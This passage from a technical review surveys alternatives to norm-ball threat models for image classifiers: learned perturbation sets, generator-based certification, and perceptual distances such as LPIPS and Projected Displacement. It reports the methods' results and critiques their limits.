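Without a model of the scene, a researcher can try to learn g. Wong and Kolter do this by training a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of images, an original x and an altered version x̃. An encoder takes both images and compresses the difference into a latent code z, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct x̃ from x and z. A third network takes only x and predicts the distribution of likely codes, and a penalty during training keeps the encoder's codes close to that prediction. After training, the decoder serves as g, and the perturbation set contains the images it produces from x and any code within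 a chosen distance of the predicted average.

They propose two tests of quality, both of which can use pairs that played no part in training:

- The set should contain an image close to the real altered one. Formally, for a small error δ there must be an x′ in S(x) with d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ, where d is some measure of image distance.
- Codes drawn at random should give the real altered image a reasonably high probability.

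They prove that a sufficiently well-trained model of this type passes both. A large enough norm ball passes the first test without any error because it contains every possible picture, so the test detects missing images but not unwanted ones.

For lighting, Wong and Kolter used about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The average error in the first test was 0.006. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical value is off by about 0.08, or 20/255. In that case, the learned set follows real lighting changes fairly well by eye, but a real photograph still differs from its nearest match by about five times the L-infinity budget of 4/255.

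They then trained networks to label the material at each point in a scene. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on photographs under varied lighting, and under the worst lighting found inside the learned set at the set's smallest and largest radii.

| Training | Varied lighting | Worst case, radius 7.35 | Worst case, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lighting angle | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
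| Real photographs under all lighting | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random images from the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

At the largest radius, adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1 to 35.4 per cent compared with training on the real photographs, but lowered accuracy under varied lighting from 45.2 to 41.7 per cent. The worst-case images came from the same generator as the training images, so the gain shows only that the method works against images from that generator. Photographs taken under difficult real lamps would be a stronger test.

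A second experiment, which also tested norm-ball training, used a learned set covering 12 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and fog. Ordinary training gave 10.1 per cent accuracy on the worst images in the set at the largest radius. L2 training raised this to 20.6 per cent, L-infinity training to 23.6, and adversarial training on the learned set to 55.6. Norm-ball training therefore gave some protection against this damage. The comparison favours training on the learned set, though, because only that training included the kinds of damage in the test.

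### Changing a face without pairs

Paired photographs are expensive to collect. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) avoids them by using StyleGAN, a face generator. As in BigGAN, the early layers control coarse features, here including pose, and the late layers mainly affect colours.

Their method, AdvMix, splits the latent code into coarse numbers, which may affect the correct label, and fine numbers, which should not. To alter a photograph, it first finds a code that reproduces it. It then keeps the coarse numbers and searches for fine numbers that make the classifier fail, starting from up to five random choices. The classifier then trains on the resulting images with the original label. The table shows how accurately classifiers detect smiles in unaltered photographs from CelebA, a collection of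 celebrity faces.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% |
| L-infinity, budget 4/255 | 91.11% |
| L-infinity, budget 8/255 | 89.29% |
| Random fine numbers | 90.36% |
| AdvMix | 92.29% |

AdvMix removed about a fifth of the errors. Gowal and colleagues write that norm-ball training consistently reduces accuracy on unaltered images, but with the smaller budget it did so for only three of the four facial attributes they tested, and it slightly increased accuracy for smiles.

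The method holds pose fixed, so it does not test viewpoint. It also does not isolate lighting, although changing the colours of a face can resemble a change of light. The split must also be right for the task. Swapping the fine numbers can add make-up, which is harmless for a smile detector but would change the correct answer for a make-up detector.

In a further experiment, Gowal and colleagues compared searching for variations with sampling them at random, using generators trained on red, green and blue digits. When all three colours were equally common, a simple classifier trained on random recolourings scored 88.55 per cent, and one trained with AdvMix, the search method, scored 85.07. When 99.9 per cent of the generator's training digits were red, random recolouring fell to 53.56 per cent and AdvMix stayed at 85.00. A search can find variations that the generator rarely produces, but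 only if the generator has learned them.

More recent work uses image generators that follow text prompts. *SeFaR* (2026) uses one type, diffusion models, to alter photographs and look for the concepts that make a network fail. As a testing method, it can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain.

### Auditing a face classifier by angle

Bharadhwaj and colleagues wanted to prove robustness rather than test for it. They grant that certified training against L_p changes, which trains a network so that its robustness can be proved, works at the scale of modern networks. But they object that such changes "do not directly relate to semantic changes in the image". They add that certified training was far from covering pixel changes as large as those caused by a 5-degree turn of the face at reasonable accuracy, though they do not measure the pixel change in that example. They criticize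 the norm ball only for what it leaves out, and do not claim that it contains images with a different meaning.

AuditAI, a system by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, checks a classifier with "unit tests" that each cover one kind of variation. In one example, a program that detects eyeglasses must give the same answer at every face angle below 30 degrees as it gives for the frontal view. Proving this by bounding the pixels of the generated images would give bounds that are much too loose, so the researchers train the classifier and the generator to share an encoder, which turns a photograph into a latent code. The classifier decides from that code, so the proof can cover a range of codes without passing through pixel space.

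They tested pose with the eyeglasses detector and brightness with a classifier that detects vegetation on towers. The table gives the verified error, the share of test images for which the proof of a correct answer fails.

| Largest change in the latent code | Pose | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 35% |
| 2.0 | 48% | 49% |
| 3.0 | 53% | 54% |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so a guarantee is of little use once the verified error nears 50 per cent. A more serious problem is that Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not convert the latent changes into degrees or light levels, so readers cannot tell whether the system can prove anything about a 5-degree turn.

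The ImageNet experiment compared AuditAI with certified training on a norm ball. The introduction reports that AuditAI allowed pixel changes 25 per cent larger at the same verified accuracy of 88 per cent. The results section instead gives 20 per cent at a verified *error* of 0.88 and 17 per cent at an error of 0.50, which agrees with the detailed results. Measured in the latent code, the advantage looks far greater, at 20 per cent of the code's usual size compared with 0.21 per cent. But the gain in L2 is about a fifth, which is small compared with the gap between the size of a norm ball and the pixel change from turning a head.

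Bharadhwaj and colleagues also checked whether the proofs held when they changed the brightness of real pixels. Of 1,000 images with a certificate for a latent change of 0.5, 96 were open to attack in pixel space. They present this as evidence of robustness, but it also means a proof about brightness in the latent code can fail to protect against an actual change of brightness. Their program for finding attackable images relies on loose bounds, so some of the 96 may not have been real failures.

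### What a proof over a generator covers

The more direct approach joins the generator to the classifier and treats them as one network with z as its input. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, prove statements of the form

for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, f(g(z, x)) = y

where f is the classifier and y the correct label. Generators often end with a smooth, S-shaped function that keeps pixel values in range, and verification programs handle such curves badly. Wu and colleagues first replace each curve with a simpler region that contains it. If the proof fails, they check whether the apparent counterexample is real. If it exists only because the region is too large, they tighten the region around that point and try again. They applied the method to learned changes in brightness, contrast, blur, fog and size, but not to changes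 of viewpoint.

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) considered changes in the direction a head faces. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image, then drew a straight line between the two latent codes. Points along the line produce heads at intermediate angles, and they aimed to prove that a baldness classifier gives the same answer for all of them. The line becomes a bent path in pixel space. Any convex bound on this path must include the average of the two end images, which is a double exposure. Their program, ApproxLine, follows the path as a chain of short segments and replaces groups of nearby segments with boxes when the chain grows too long.

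ApproxLine can also prove that an answer holds for at least a given share of the path. In a worked example, one box holds 60 per cent of the images and passes. The remaining segment contains a point that fails, so the program guarantees at least 60 per cent. However, a mirror image differs slightly from a turned head because it moves a hair parting or a scar to the other side of the face, which matters for identifying someone but not for detecting baldness.

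In some tasks the correct answer should change with z. *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) studies a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane line. The researchers trained a generator on 10,000 simulated pictures, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, to draw the camera image for any distance and angle to the line. They divided a range of distances and angles into 400 cells and tried to prove that the estimate stays within 0.25 metres of the true distance throughout each cell. The angles run from about −2 to 10 degrees, so each cell covers a little over half a degree. If the proof fails, the program can usually return a distance and angle at which the estimate is wrong, which is easier to act on than a pattern of pixel noise.

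All these guarantees apply to images from the generator, which is why Serrano and colleagues call their result correctness "modulo the learned decoder". The average SSIM between their generated images and the originals was only 0.823.

If every face in the generator's training data had even lighting, its images of the head turned by 10 degrees will lack the shadows that a real lamp produces. A classifier could then pass the proof and still fail on a face near a window. If the generator gradually changes the person's features as it turns the head, a classifier that detects the change of person will fail the proof, while one that does not will pass. The invariance attacks on digits show the same problem.

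Wu and colleagues point out that when a proof fails, a person can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced a bad image. A successful proof provides no image to inspect. Checking random samples helps but can miss rare faults. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave generated chest X-rays to an existing pneumonia detector, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 75 per cent as the latent changes grew. The drop could mean that some images no longer showed the intended condition, or only that they looked less like real X-rays.

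A norm ball could close part of the gap between generated and real images. Suppose every real view x̃ lies within a distance δ of some generated image. The classifier is certain to handle x̃ correctly if it keeps the right answer in a ball of radius δ around every generated image:

f(g(z, x) + η) = y for all ‖z‖ ≤ ε and ‖η‖ ≤ δ

The generator models the large, structured change, and the ball covers the small errors that remain. This works only if δ is small. The typical error in the learned lighting set, 0.08 per pixel value, amounts to an L2 distance of about 30 on the reference image, ten times the budget of 3.

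Researchers working on vehicles that steer or brake using a camera have to choose between a rich image generator and a simple one. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) found that the latent code of an earlier generator varied irrelevant background details and allowed many images the camera would never produce. Replacing that generator with a model that draws exactly one image for each state of the vehicle gave much tighter bounds on the vehicle's possible movements. The range computed with the earlier generator was 2 to 637 times larger.

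*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) argues that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. Its method uses a generator with a bounded latent code and combines several kinds of search and proof. On an emergency braking benchmark with the older generator, the method settled every starting state, including the 38 per cent that the best previous verifier had left open. On a colour version with a newer generator, it settled over 80 per cent. Removing variation makes a proof easier and can exclude images that no camera would produce, but it can also exclude real shadows, weather and wear. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the image model is faithful.

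### Keeping the image and changing the distance

The other alternative to the norm ball still bounds the difference between two images but measures it differently. It requires neither a scene model nor a generator of altered images.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, the measure that stayed fairly stable in Zuo and Deng's test with camera noise. To compute it, a program passes each image through a neural network and collects the outputs of its internal layers. It scales those outputs so that every position and layer contributes comparably, and joins them into one long list φ(x). The distance is

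d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Laidlaw and colleagues asked people how noticeable 14 kinds of adversarial change were. Their answers had a correlation of 0.58 with L2, 0.68 with SSIM, and 0.81 to 0.85 with LPIPS computed with ordinary networks. The correlation was only 0.61 to 0.70 when LPIPS was computed with adversarially trained networks.

They then trained classifiers on the worst images within a fixed LPIPS distance. One such classifier scored 68 per cent against an attack that slightly warps the image and 73 per cent against one that changes its colours. Training directly on each attack gave 76 and 81 per cent, while L2 training gave only 15 and 60. Protection therefore carried over to attacks the classifier had not trained on, though its scores were 8 points lower than with direct training.

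Laidlaw and colleagues describe attacks that include pixel changes under several norms, warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. Warping and recolouring act on a flat picture and do not reproduce the effects of moving a camera or lamp. Laidlaw and colleagues also set out to cover changes that people cannot see, whereas a 10-degree turn of the head is visible. A larger LPIPS budget might include the turn, but the definition does not require changes within that budget to preserve a person's identity.

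Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, raise another objection to distances based on neural networks: an attacker can fool the network that measures the distance. Their alternative, Projected Displacement, uses training images directly. For each comparison image x̃ with a different label from x, let v = x̃ − x. The threat of a change δ is the largest value of

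2(δ · v) / ‖v‖²

over all the comparison images, or zero if every value is negative. A change that goes halfway to a comparison image therefore has a threat of at least 1, while an equally large change away from all of them has a threat of zero. On ImageNet they use 50 comparison images from each of the other 999 categories. The permitted set is convex, so existing attack programs can search it easily.

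The tests of Projected Displacement covered 30 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity. A single L-infinity budget could not include most of this damage while excluding photographs with a different label, but Projected Displacement could. It did about as well as DreamSim, a neural distance trained on people's judgements of similarity. The damage included changes in brightness, contrast and saturation across the whole image, but not a moved lamp or a new viewpoint.

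Projected Displacement may not handle a new viewpoint. By simple algebra, a change has a threat of at most 1 exactly when the altered image is at least as close to x, in L2 distance, as to every comparison image. For a face-recognition system, the comparison images could include strangers photographed from the side. Adini and colleagues' experiment suggests that a side view of a man would often be closer to one of those photographs than to his own frontal photograph. Projected Displacement would then class the change of viewpoint as unsafe.

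The measure may also permit too much. If no comparison image lies within 60 of x in L2, the permitted set at a threshold of 1 contains the whole L2 ball of radius 30. Many images plausibly meet this condition, since two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues shifted the category that people saw with changes of size 30. Muthukumar and colleagues' test could not reveal this problem because all their unsafe examples replaced one photograph entirely with another. The measure would also count the small traffic light's change from red to green as safe.
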